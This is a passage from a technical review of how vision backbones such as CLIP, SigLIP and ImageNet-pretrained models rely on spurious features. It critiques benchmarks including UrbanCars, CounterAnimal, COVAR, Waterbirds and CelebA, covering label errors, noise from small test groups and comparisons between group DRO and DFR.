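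Sarridis and colleagues conclude that increasing model size stops helping as biases become more complex, based on a comparison of CelebA, which has one spurious feature, and UrbanCars, which has two. These two benchmarks cannot show that the number of spurious features makes the difference, because they also differ in almost everything else. CelebA contains real faces while UrbanCars contains cars pasted onto backgrounds, and their class descriptions have nothing in common.

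A breakdown of UrbanCars is more convincing, because it keeps the task the same. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when the scene and the accompanying object both matched the car, 0.49 when only the scene conflicted, 0.25 when only the object did, and 0.16 when both did. The correlation between the number of pretraining images and accuracy stayed between 0.50 and 0.61. Larger models seem to gain most where the context helps, though they tended to do slightly better even when both cues conflicted.

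The correlation with data size may depend heavily on a few very small datasets. For models trained on CommonPool, an unfiltered web collection, average UrbanCars WGA rose from 21.2% with 13 million images to 40.7% with 128 million and 62.0% with a billion, but was 60.8% with 12.8 billion. The models trained on 13 million images had an ImageNet accuracy of 3.8%, so they could hardly recognize anything. For models trained on LAION, the average rose only slightly, from 60.3% with 400 million images to 62.2% with two billion. More data clearly helps when a model has very little, but these averages give no reason to expect much improvement beyond a billion images.

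### Model size in matched comparisons

To isolate the effect of model size, Sarridis and colleagues found 11 sets of models that share a family, pretraining dataset, resolution and patch size. Comparing every smaller model with every larger one in its set gives 26 pairs. On ImageNet, the larger model was better in 25 pairs, and the mean change over all 26 was +2.6 points. On CelebA, it was worse in 16 pairs, and the mean change was −0.6 points. On UrbanCars, it was better in 12 pairs and worse in 13, and the mean change was −4.2 points.

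That loss comes entirely from two related families. Nine of the pairs are SigLIP or SigLIP 2 models, which Google trained on its own WebLI dataset, and in these the larger model was 14.9 points worse on average. In the other 17 pairs, the larger model averaged 1.5 points better. The pairs overlap, because a set of four sizes contributes six pairs, so one unusual model can affect several pairs.

Some models' scores change erratically with model size. At a resolution of 256 pixels, SigLIP 2's score drops from 82.4% to 34.4% between the base and large sizes, then rises to 50.4% at the giant size. The table shows similar jumps among standard CLIP transformers. The number after the slash is the patch size in pixels, and a dash means the paper doesn't list a score.

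| Pretraining data | Base/32 | Base/16 | Large/14 | Huge/14 | bigG/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI-400M | 29.6% | 51.2% | – | – | – |
| LAION-400M | 52.0% | 66.4% | – | – | – |
| MetaCLIP-400M | 54.4% | 71.2% | – | – | – |
| DataComp-1B | 70.4% | 61.2% | – | – | – |
| LAION-2B | 66.0% | 67.2% | 72.8% | 48.8% | 78.4% |
| CommonCrawl-2.5B | 69.2% | 70.8% | 48.0% | 26.8% | 55.6% |
| DFN-5B | – | – | – | 84.8% | – |

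Among the LAION-2B models, the UrbanCars score falls 24 points from large to huge, then rises 30 points from huge to bigG. Model size alone is unlikely to explain these changes, and chance in which test pictures were chosen can't explain them either. Nearly all the UrbanCars scores are multiples of 0.4 points, which suggests about 250 test pictures per group. With that many pictures, the standard error of a single score is about three points.

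### Patch size and resolution

In seven matched pairs, going from 16-pixel to 32-pixel patches lowered UrbanCars WGA by 6.8 points on average and raised CelebA WGA by 1.6. On UrbanCars, the three models pretrained on about 400 million images lost between 14 and 22 points, while the four pretrained on a billion or more gained 1.3 on average. One of those four comparisons is doubtful because the DataComp-1B model with the smaller patches also did worse on ImageNet, which happened in no other pair. Mehta and colleagues found a loss of about seven points from larger patches when they trained linear heads on Waterbirds. Small patches therefore probably help in some settings, but the UrbanCars results don't support a general rule.

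Higher resolution raised worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by 3.4 points on average over 25 matched comparisons and made almost no difference on CelebA. Individual models again changed by much more than the average. Going from 224 to 378 pixels raised worst-group accuracy from 46.1% to 76.8% for the huge MetaCLIP 2 model and lowered it from 52.0% to 31.2% for the bigG version, which was trained on the same data.

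### Whether curation explains a 25-point gap

Sarridis and colleagues' strongest claim is about data quality. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated dataset of about two billion images, averaged 78.7% worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. Models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, which the researchers describe as unfiltered, averaged 54.1%. They attribute the 25-point gap to curation alone.

The comparison doesn't support this, because models trained on different datasets also belong to different families. DFNDR-2B is the training set of MobileCLIP2, a family of small, fast models, and the average scores for the dataset are nearly the same as those for the family. The averages and standard deviations for MetaCLIP-5.4B are identical to those for the Perception Encoder (PE) family on all three benchmarks, so they evidently describe the same five models. No analysis of these models can separate the effect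 of the dataset from that of the family.

Besides being filtered, DFNDR-2B also differs from CommonCrawl-2.5B because it is "reinforced" with synthetic captions and the outputs of stronger models, so models trained on it learn partly from those stronger models. DFN-2B, a related filtered dataset without the reinforcement, averaged 62.8%, about the same as the loosely filtered LAION-2B at 62.2%. CommonCrawl-2.5B may itself be filtered, since the OpenCLIP models trained on 2.5 billion Common Crawl images appear to be MetaCLIP's own, and MetaCLIP balances its data by topic.

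Comparing CommonPool with DataComp is a fairer test, because DataComp is a filtered version of CommonPool. At the billion-image scale, both averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars. The DataComp models were far better on ImageNet (77.3% against 54.0%) and CelebA (81.1% against 52.7%), though the two groups probably also differ in model size. Among the 400-million-image datasets, the curated MetaCLIP averaged 47.5% on UrbanCars and LAION 60.3%. MetaCLIP was ahead in both base-size comparisons in the table above, so its low average must come from other models.

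The best evidence that curation helps on UrbanCars comes from the huge CLIP transformer, which scored 84.8% when trained on the heavily filtered DFN-5B and 48.8% when trained on LAION-2B. However, DFN-5B is also larger than LAION-2B, and the LAION-2B model does much worse than models close to it in size. Curation may well help, but these results cannot show by how much.

The overlap also makes it hard to compare architectures. ConvNeXt models averaged 61.9%, standard CLIP transformers 53.3% and ResNets 50.8%, but standard deviations within these families ranged from 9 to 18 points. A mid-sized SigLIP transformer scored highest on both bias benchmarks, with 86.4% on UrbanCars and 89.2% on CelebA.

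### Sensitivity to the prompt

The wording of the prompts that describe each class could explain at least some of the jumps between similar models. Sarridis and colleagues avoided the words "urban" and "country", which would have described the background as well as the car. They instead used "a photo of a {subtype} car", with "compact", "sports" and "sedan" for urban cars and "truck", "jeep" and "pickup" for country cars. Few people would write some of the resulting phrases, such as "a photo of a truck car", in a caption.

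A zero-shot head also has no threshold fitted to the task. If a model's text vectors for country cars are slightly closer to every picture than its text vectors for urban cars, the model will label too many cars as country cars. WGA will then fall because accuracy on urban cars is low, even if the background has no influence. A trained head would correct this offset using the labels. Accuracies for all eight groups would let a reader distinguish such an offset from reliance on the cues, but the paper reports only the lowest.

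The correlations are slight evidence that the models favor one type of car. Model size had a correlation of 0.05 with worst-group accuracy (WGA), lower than its correlation with the score for any of the four parts of the breakdown by conflict. If the scores in the breakdown average over both types of car, a preference for one type would largely cancel out in those scores but not in WGA.

Sarridis and colleagues repeated the CelebA and UrbanCars tests with the 80 sentence templates normally used for ImageNet. The correlation with model size still fell from 0.68 on ImageNet to 0.49 on CelebA and 0.19 on UrbanCars, while the correlation with data size stayed at about 0.5 (0.53, 0.52 and 0.49). They take this as confirmation of the main results. It does confirm that data size is the better predictor, but it undercuts the claim that model size is irrelevant to UrbanCars, because a correlation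 of 0.19 across 194 models is statistically significant. They marked the same value as significant for image resolution in the original analysis. The ImageNet test used the 80 templates from the start, so its correlation with data size should not have changed, but it fell from 0.59 to 0.53. The paper gives no scores for individual models under the new prompts, so it remains unknown whether the large SigLIP 2 still collapses.

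Other studies show that prompts can matter this much. *SAGE* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a zero-shot WGA of 27.6% on Waterbirds for CLIP ViT-L/14. Choosing templates separately for each image, favouring those that separated the classes most, raised this to 47.8% with the same weights. *Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) reports 59.4% for apparently the same model without this selection. The two baselines without selection differ by 32 points, more than most differences between backbones in this field.

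Setlur and colleagues also tried telling the model to ignore the spurious feature. They conclude that this does not help, and on Waterbirds it added only two points. On CelebA, however, WGA rose from 77.7% to 86.7%. (They describe the CelebA task as predicting gender, with hair colour as the spurious feature. If that is not a slip, their scores are not comparable with the usual ones.)

### Why scale might not help

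Setlur and colleagues tested CLIP transformers of three sizes with different amounts of pretraining data, along with language models on text tasks. As models and datasets grew, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy stayed the same or widened. The same models were very good at recognizing the spurious feature itself, and this ability improved with scale. For example, CLIP ViT-L/14 identified the background in Waterbirds with 90.6% accuracy on the worst group.

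WGA can improve while the gap stays constant, as long as average accuracy rises by the same amount. When Setlur and colleagues trained linear heads on labelled data to minimize the worst group's loss, larger models and datasets gave higher WGA. The larger backbones therefore contained more usable information about the birds, which the heads made from text did not use. In the comparisons by Izmailov and colleagues, the advantage of better backbones also often appeared only after DFR replaced the head.

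Setlur and colleagues explain the failure with a simplified model of contrastive pretraining, where the downstream task's spurious correlation also appears in the pretraining captions. If most captioned waterbirds are on water, a caption that mentions a waterbird also predicts water. Training then produces image features that give the background more weight than the bird, and it produces almost identical text vectors for "waterbird" and "water background". They prove that in this model, even unlimited pretraining data leaves zero-shot accuracy worse than guessing on pictures where the correlation fails, because more data of the same kind only reinforces the correlation. The proof does not rule out a benefit from data with a weaker correlation, which curation might provide.

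### CounterAnimal

*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* found that larger CLIP models were less affected by backgrounds. Its test set, CounterAnimal, consists of photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people post wildlife sightings. The researchers collected 300 to 800 photographs per species, removed unclear ones and labelled each background by hand. They ran a CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M on the photographs and kept the classes in which its accuracy differed by more than five points between backgrounds. In each class, they labelled photographs with the highest-accuracy background "easy" and those with the lowest-accuracy background "hard". For polar bears, for example, accuracy was 97.6% on snow and 70.9% on grass. The final set has 45 classes, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

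Every CLIP model tested did worse on the hard group when choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The table gives the drop in percentage points.

| Pretraining data | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 | ViT-bigG/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 20.9 | 17.6 | – | – |
| LAION-2B | 20.0 | 16.0 | 12.6 | 10.6 |
| OpenAI-400M | 16.5 | 15.1 | – | – |
| DataComp-1B | 16.1 | 9.4 | – | – |
| DFN-2B | 14.4 | 10.2 | – | – |
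| DFN-5B | – | – | 9.4 | – |

Both size and filtering are associated with smaller drops, and the trends are far smoother than on UrbanCars. Going from LAION-400M to LAION-2B, which has five times as many images, reduced the drop by only one or two points. Replacing LAION-2B with the filtered DataComp-1B, which has half as many images, reduced it by four to seven points. The large model trained on DataComp-1B had a smaller drop than the much bigger bigG model trained on LAION-2B. More accurate models have less room for a large drop, but the researchers report that their findings also hold for effective robustness, which takes overall accuracy into account.

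ImageNet classifiers were also more robust than CLIP models on this test. A ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet dropped by 10.0 points, less than any CLIP version of that architecture, and ConvNeXt-L dropped by only 7.7. Part of this gap comes from the test's design, since researchers used a CLIP model to choose the backgrounds. Spurious ImageNet has the reverse problem because its pictures were selected using ImageNet classifiers. Each test is harder for the kind of model used to build it, so neither can settle whether training on captions or labels leads to less reliance on spurious features.

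A separate fine-tuning experiment in the same paper is a better test of CLIP's training objective. The researchers fine-tuned CLIP on pictures of nine classes, each shown against its own background colour 80% of the time. Fine-tuning with CLIP's objective gave no meaningful advantage over ordinary supervised training, even when the captions mentioned the colour.

Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, support a more modest version of the comparison with ImageNet classifiers. They tested 84 zero-shot CLIP models and 127 ImageNet models on ImageNet validation images labelled for how each is unusual. At a given overall accuracy, CLIP models did better than ImageNet models on six of ten factors, including small objects and unusual colours, but had no advantage on unusual backgrounds. CLIP models trained on OpenAI's data did better on those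 backgrounds than models trained on LAION. Models trained on 80 million, 400 million and two billion LAION images all followed the same trend. OpenAI's data also gave smaller drops than LAION-400M on CounterAnimal, but on UrbanCars LAION-400M leads by at least 15 points at both patch sizes.

### COVAR

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) argue in *Concept Regions Matter* that most of the accuracy drop on CounterAnimal has causes other than the background, such as animals in less familiar poses. To find out which parts of an image led to a prediction, they grouped image patches with similar features, blocked the model's attention to one group at a time, and measured how much the similarity between the image and the predicted class fell. They attributed an error to the background if the most influential regions overlapped mainly with it.

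CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of CounterAnimal's easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but the background caused only 6.2% and 7.3% of those errors, respectively. The background therefore caused errors on 2.0% of the easy photographs and 3.4% of the hard ones, which explains about a tenth of the 14.5-point difference in error rates. In about 60% of the errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

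The method probably understates the role of the background. If water helps CLIP recognize a water bird, removing the water can make it confuse the bird with a similar species. The method would then identify the bird as the influential region and count the error as a confusion between species, even though the model's dependence on water caused it. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) avoids this objection by isolating the animal from its background before classifying it. For some CLIP models, including a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp, this hardly changed the difference between CounterAnimal's groups. For those models at least, the animals in the hard group must themselves be harder to recognize.

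Agarwal and colleagues built COVAR to vary one thing at a time. They took 50 pictures from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 different settings, such as a beach or a kitchen. They then made 11 more versions of each edited picture by changing the object's scale or viewpoint, or by flipping, rotating, shifting or cropping, giving 396,000 images in total. Changing only the background lowered the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 by 24 points on average, with drops ranging from almost none in some classes to more than 50 points in others. The editing model may also have altered some of the objects, which would add to the drop.

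One audit covered 18 CLIP and SigLIP models. Changing the scale caused the greatest reliance on the background, roughly doubling the share of errors caused by the background in most models. For ViT-B/32 trained on DataComp-1B, the share rose from 23.6% to 50.7%. Changing the viewpoint lowered accuracy almost as much but hardly affected this share, so the fall in accuracy alone would have been a misleading measure of reliance on the background.

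For base models trained on DataComp-1B, the background drove 14.2% of errors with 16-pixel patches and 23.6% with 32-pixel patches. OpenAI's models differed slightly in the other direction (15.6% with 16-pixel patches and 14.0% with 32-pixel patches), except in the scale test. Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion that smaller patches consistently reduce reliance on the background is therefore too strong.

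### Agreement on data, disagreement on size

Several models appear in more than one of these studies, which allows a direct comparison. The COVAR columns give the share of errors caused by the background.

| Model | CounterAnimal drop | COVAR, new backgrounds | COVAR, changed scale | UrbanCars WGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 16.0 | 16.9% | 35.5% | 72.8% |
| ViT-H/14, LAION-2B | 12.6 | 16.4% | 33.8% | 48.8% |
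| ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B | 10.6 | 17.8% | 32.7% | 78.4% |
| ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 9.4 | 15.7% | 30.2% | – |
| ViT-L/14, DFN-2B | 10.2 | 15.7% | 29.6% | – |
| ViT-H/14, DFN-5B | 9.4 | 16.2% | 29.4% | 84.8% |

With the architecture fixed, models trained on the filtered datasets outperform those trained on LAION-2B in every available comparison. On COVAR, the advantage is only about one point when the background changes but four to six points when the scale changes. All of these studies recommend better data over more data, which seems sound for backgrounds. However, the filters differ, and none of the studies isolates which property of a filtered dataset helps.

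CounterAnimal and COVAR give different results for model size. Among the LAION-2B models, larger ones had clearly smaller drops on CounterAnimal. On COVAR they were slightly more accurate, but the background drove about the same share of their errors, except for a small decline when the scale changed. *From What to How* (2025) found the same pattern as CounterAnimal. It measured how well CLIP transformers separate pictures of a class from misleading ones, including cases from 50 cues that Neuhaus and colleagues had found in ImageNet, and larger versions consistently did better. They were also better at telling the class apart from unrelated ones, so part of the gain probably comes from better recognition in general. That would explain most of the results, since a larger model would recognize more objects and so be more accurate on hard pictures, while its remaining errors would depend on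 the background about as much as a smaller model's.

UrbanCars doesn't fit this account. The huge LAION-2B model scores 24 points lower than the large one on UrbanCars, but at least as well on CounterAnimal, COVAR and CelebA. Conversely, the base SigLIP 2 model with 32-pixel patches had the largest share of background-driven errors on COVAR with new backgrounds (36.0%), but its worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 79.2%, higher than that of most models in the audit's matched comparisons. Such mismatches should be rare if UrbanCars measured a general tendency to rely on context. The low correlation between UrbanCars results and model size may therefore reflect the benchmark's unusual task and prompts as much as the number of its cues.

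Filtering pretraining data can also worsen social bias. Ghate, Slaughter and Wilson (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, examined the associations CLIP models make between social groups and other concepts. Pretraining data predicted the strength of these associations, and datasets filtered to improve accuracy tended to produce stronger ones. A filter that keeps the image-caption pairs most useful for recognizing objects is not designed to remove stereotypes about people, and may favour them if typical pictures match their captions best.

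## Tests of whether the benchmarks measure what they claim

A backbone can improve worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds either because its classifier relies less on the background or because it recognizes birds better against any background. The accuracy for every group would distinguish these explanations, but most comparisons of backbones report only the lowest. The benchmarks also have flaws, such as test groups of fewer than 200 pictures and land birds labelled as waterbirds.

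### Reliance and recognition

Classifiers A and B in the table are invented. Both have a WGA of 70%, but A depends heavily on the background, while B hardly uses it and is simply poor at recognizing birds. The last column gives the drop in accuracy from a matching to a conflicting background, averaged over the two types of bird.

| Classifier | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Landbird on land | WGA | Mean drop |
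|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (invented) | 98% | 70% | 78% | 99% | 70% | 24.5 |
| B (invented) | 72% | 70% | 71% | 73% | 70% | 2.0 |
| DeiT | 98.5% | 73.3% | 78.7% | 99.1% | 73.3% | 22.8 |
| CLIP, modified | 81.4% | 74.6% | 74.4% | 85.7% | 74.4% | 9.1 |

The DeiT and CLIP accuracies come from *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024), which tested whether removing some of a network's internal components reduces its reliance on the background. The modified CLIP and the unmodified DeiT differ by one point in worst-group accuracy, but DeiT's accuracy drops more than twice as much when the background conflicts with the bird.

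*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) derives the same ambiguity for a linear classifier on normally distributed features. The classifier's worst-group error depends on how strongly it responds to the spurious feature and to the core feature. A stronger response to the bird can therefore offset a stronger response to the background and leave WGA unchanged.

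The two measures may often agree. WGA and the mean drop rank the six unmodified backbones in the 2024 study in the same order: DINOv2, Swin, DINO, MaxViT, DeiT, CLIP.

The drop is an imperfect measure too, because a classifier with very high or very low accuracy has little room for one. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds, Backgrounds* (2022) corrects for this. It adds random noise either to the object or to the background of a picture. If a_fg and a_bg are the accuracies with a noisy object and a noisy background, and ā is their average, the relative foreground sensitivity is

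$$\text{RFS}=\frac{a_{bg}-a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}$$

A ten-point difference in accuracy scores 0.33 when the accuracies are 90% and 80%, but 0.10 when they are 55% and 45%. The test used linear heads on frozen backbones and ten classes, including birds, cars and ships. All the classifiers exceeded 90% accuracy on ordinary pictures, so differences in recognition can explain little of the result.

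Transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k (ViT) depended more on the object than those pretrained on ImageNet-1k (DeiT), as the Waterbirds results would suggest. Larger patches and contrastive training (SimCLR and CLIP) reduced this dependence, and adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest scores. However, noise only hides the background, whereas a conflicting background is evidence for the wrong class, so a classifier could do well on this test and still fail on Waterbirds.

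### Three criteria for a valid benchmark

In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) asked whether different benchmarks favour the same mitigation methods. They began with scores from *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a comparison involving more than 10,000 trained models. Across methods, scores on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with scores on CelebA and were negatively correlated with scores on NICO++, a set of photographs of objects in six contexts such as grass or dim light. DFR was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

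That reversal is less stable than it looks. In Yang and colleagues' results without group labels, DFR scores highest on both benchmarks. Its NICO++ score also has a standard deviation of 3.8 points over three runs, and most other methods score within eight points of it.

Bell and colleagues propose that a valid benchmark should meet three criteria:

- **ERM failure:** ordinary training leaves some groups with much lower accuracy than others.
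- **Discriminative power:** different methods get different WGAs.
- **Convergent validity:** the benchmark agrees most with benchmarks that pose a similar difficulty.

To measure that difficulty, they train one model with ERM and another with a loss that gives small groups more weight. They then compare the probabilities that the two models assign to the correct labels Y of the worst group's test images X:

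$$K=\log\frac{P(Y\mid X,\,M_{\text{reweighted}})}{P(Y\mid X,\,M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

A high K means that the worst group becomes much easier to classify once training discourages the shortcut. In a check of K on Waterbirds, strengthening the correlation or adding noise to the birds raised it, while adding noise to the backgrounds lowered it.

The table gives the results for ten benchmarks. The two spread columns are standard deviations in percentage points. Convergent validity is how quickly a benchmark's agreement with others falls as the difference between their K values grows, so higher is better.

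| Benchmark | K | Spread of ERM accuracy over groups | Spread of WGA over methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| Coloured MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
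| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

ImageNetBG, which groups ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, fails all three criteria. MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants fail only convergent validity. Bell and colleagues treat the rest as valid, along with NICO++. They built Citybirds as a version of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, and Animals vs. Plants as a control with no usable spurious feature. The control shows that a benchmark can have unequal groups even when no shortcut causes the inequality. However, the criteria have no stated cut-offs, and MetaShift passes although its spread across methods is less than one point larger than ImageNetBG's.

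They advise computing K for one's own dataset, finding the valid benchmark with the closest K, and using the method that does best there. A simpler alternative is to use the method with the best average over the valid benchmarks. In a test on eight datasets, the closest benchmark led to the best choice, or tied for it, on five. Averaged over all eight, the methods chosen this way had a WGA only about 0.3 points higher than group DRO, the best method when all benchmarks were counted, and 0.5 points lower than the method chosen by averaging over valid benchmarks. A loss of almost eight points on MetaShift accounts for that deficit.

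All of this concerns mitigation methods on a fixed ResNet-50, or on BERT for text, so it applies to rankings of backbones only by analogy, and the analogy sometimes fails. CelebA separates methods much better than Waterbirds does, but backbones much worse. In the privacy study by Zhang, Pang and Mauw, the same four backbones spanned almost 18 points on Waterbirds and two on CelebA. K also depends on the backbone. In the 2024 study, DINOv2's accuracies on the four Waterbirds groups have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so Waterbirds barely meets the ERM failure criterion with DINOv2.

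### Bird classes in ImageNet-21k

ImageNet-21k's classes include many of the bird types in Waterbirds, so a new head on a backbone pretrained with those labels only has to sort birds the backbone has already learned to recognize into waterbirds and landbirds. High worst-group accuracy may then show that pretraining taught the core feature directly, not that it made the model generally resistant to misleading backgrounds.

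Izmailov and colleagues warn against using Waterbirds as a main measure of feature learning, and the overlap is one reason their warning applies especially to large-scale pretraining. The overlap is a problem for anyone who wants to know whether ImageNet-21k would help with machine parts, though not for someone who wants to classify birds.

Other evidence suggests that the benefit of large-scale pretraining extends beyond birds. ImageNet-21k transformers did better on the noise test, which covered ten varied classes, although their pretraining recipes also differed. Yang and colleagues found that WGA rose consistently as pretraining moved from ImageNet-1k to ImageNet-21k to the hashtag-labelled SWAG. But the advantage of ImageNet-21k almost disappeared on the gray-hair task. None of these studies ran the direct test, which would be to pretrain on ImageNet-21k without its bird classes.

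### Small groups and random seeds

Worst-group accuracy (WGA) depends on the rarest pictures, so it is noisier than average accuracy. If blond men are as rare in CelebA's test set as in its training set, the test set has about 170 of them. At a WGA of 45%, the choice of test pictures alone then gives a standard error of almost four points. Waterbirds has roughly 640 test pictures of waterbirds on land, so its standard error at the same WGA is below two points. Comparing backbones on the same pictures cancels some of this noise.

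The random seed, which sets the order of the training images and other random choices in training, adds more variation. For ERM on Waterbirds, Yang and colleagues report a WGA of 69.1% with a standard deviation of 4.7 points over three seeds. If two backbones varied that much, the difference between their three-run averages would have a standard error of nearly four points. The standard deviation for DFR was only 0.2 points, so comparing backbones by their WGA under DFR may require fewer runs.

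Seeds also affect results on datasets other than birds. *An Empirical Investigation into Benchmarking Model Multiplicity for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) found that changing the seed affected accuracy on a racial minority in a dataset of faces more than changing the training settings did. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) describes earlier work with several pretrained models in which results varied enough between seeds to cast doubt on the value of mitigation methods.

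Repeating the fine-tuning also does not capture variation between pretraining runs. A downloaded backbone comes from a single run, and another run of the same recipe might give a different WGA.

### Choosing settings with group labels

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found that group labels matter more for choosing among trained models than for training them. Yang and colleagues compared several rules for deciding when to stop training with a rule that always picked the highest worst-group accuracy (WGA). Stopping at the best average accuracy lowered WGA by 18.6 points on CelebA, 30.9 on CheXpert and 15.0 on average over six datasets. Stopping at the best worst-class accuracy, which needs only class labels, lowered it by 5.0 points on CelebA and 1.8 on average. LaBonte and colleagues likewise found that selecting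 by worst-class accuracy led to the same class-balancing method as selecting by WGA on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments.

Published worst-group accuracy (WGA) depends on the tuning as well as the backbone. For a ResNet-50 trained with empirical risk minimization (ERM) on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues reported a WGA of 41.1%, Izmailov and colleagues reported 44.0% with default settings, and Yang and colleagues reported 57.6% after trying 16 settings and selecting by worst-class accuracy. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023), ERM exceeded 60% with two combinations of learning rate and weight decay.

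Group labels help only if the validation set contains enough of the rare group. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) limited most of their datasets to 800 training and 200 validation images, which left two validation images in the smallest group (Waterbirds has 133). Accuracy on a group of two can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and they found that having so few images made model selection unreliable.

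### Wrong labels in Waterbirds and CelebA

*MaskTune* (2022) reports two faults in Waterbirds. Some species of land bird are labeled "waterbird" because of confusion between similar names, and some of the background photographs already contain other birds. After fixing both faults, the researchers got a WGA of 80.8% with ERM, which they compare with the original 60%. The corrections probably explain only part of that difference. Other research teams got about 69% with the same architecture on the uncorrected data, and group DRO scored 89.3% on the corrected data, no better than the 90.5% that Sagawa and colleagues reported on the original data.

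LaBonte and colleagues note that most researchers still use the uncorrected labels. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) lists three land birds, the Eastern Towhee, Western Meadowlark and Western Wood Pewee, as waterbirds. CUB has about 59 pictures per species, so these three would make up roughly 7% of the images labeled as waterbirds. A classifier that sorted every bird correctly would then score only about 93% on those images.

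ConvNeXt Large scored 97.2% after DFR. If it was tested on the usual labels, it must have learned some of the labeling errors along with the task. A model can learn these errors because they cover whole species, and a backbone that can already tell the species apart can learn them most easily. The wrong labels may therefore give ImageNet-21k backbones a further advantage.

CelebA's errors are harder to count because hair colour is partly a matter of opinion. For *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people independently label 1,000 of its pictures. The two labellers disagreed about blond hair on 101 pictures and about gender on 23. CelebA's blond labels also conflict in 112 of 5,068 pairs of duplicate pictures. *Don't blame Dataset Shift!* reports that many apparent mistakes by a model with 89% worst-group accuracy were pictures of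 blond people labelled as not blond.

For gray hair, Wu and colleagues judged 17% of the positive labels wrong. A classifier that agreed with them could score no more than about 83% on the worse of the two gray-haired groups, yet ViT-B/16 reached a worst-group accuracy of 94.1% on this task. The network had presumably learned the labelling company's standard for gray hair. The auditors saw only cropped faces, which may explain some of the disagreement.

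### The backbone comparisons most affected

The overlap in bird classes is the biggest problem for the comparison between ImageNet-1k and ImageNet-21k on Waterbirds, where Ghosal and colleagues found gains of 12 to 45 points. It is unknown how much of those gains would remain on images of something other than birds. Their comparison of transformers with convolutional networks after ImageNet-21k pretraining is more reliable, because all six backbones were trained on the same bird labels.

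On CelebA, noise makes most rankings by base WGA unreliable. The ResNet-101 that came first among 78 models could easily have done so by chance, since the standard error is almost four points. At the top of the scale, wrong labels make it hard to interpret small differences in DFR WGA, such as the three points between ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt Large.

*SpurLens* points out that models tested zero-shot on Waterbirds may also fail because the pasted pictures look unnatural, whatever their backgrounds. UrbanCars also consists of pasted pictures, and its rankings differ from those of other tests on the same models.

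Large gaps between backbones with identically trained heads are the most reliable results. DINOv2's 28-point lead over ResNet-50 on Waterbirds is too large for random seeds or three mislabelled species to explain. DINOv2 was also pretrained without labels, so it was not trained to name bird species, though its pretraining data may have included many images of them.

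## Experiments that combine backbones with mitigation methods

Whether the backbone matters more than the mitigation method depends on the benchmark. On Waterbirds, switching to a better backbone raises worst-group accuracy about as much as retraining the head does. The method matters far more on CelebA, while the backbone matters far more on MultiNLI, a text benchmark. Most of the evidence comes from Izmailov and colleagues, who varied both the backbone and the method in one study.

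### Where group DRO's advantage comes from

Group DRO trains the whole network to reduce the loss of the worst-off group, so it could improve the features, the head or both. To find out which, Izmailov and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with ERM and another with group DRO. ERM reached a WGA of 68.8% and group DRO 90.6%. They then used DFR to fit a new head to each network on balanced data. The ERM network rose to 91.1%, while the group DRO network stayed at about 90%. Group DRO's original 22-point advantage therefore came almost entirely from the head, since better features should have kept its network ahead after both heads were replaced.

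Four other datasets gave much the same result.

| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | ERM, then DFR | Group DRO, then DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 44.0% | 90.6% | 89.4% | 91.1% |
| CivilComments | 61.0% | 80.4% | 78.8% | 77.3% |
| MultiNLI | 67.5% | 73.5% | 72.6% | 73.3% |
| Satellite images | 31.4% | 33.1% | 41.6% | 42.5% |

Group DRO beat ERM on all four before DFR, by as much as 47 points. After DFR, the two were always within two points. Group DRO was tuned over many settings while ERM mostly used defaults, so poor tuning of group DRO cannot explain the small gap after DFR.

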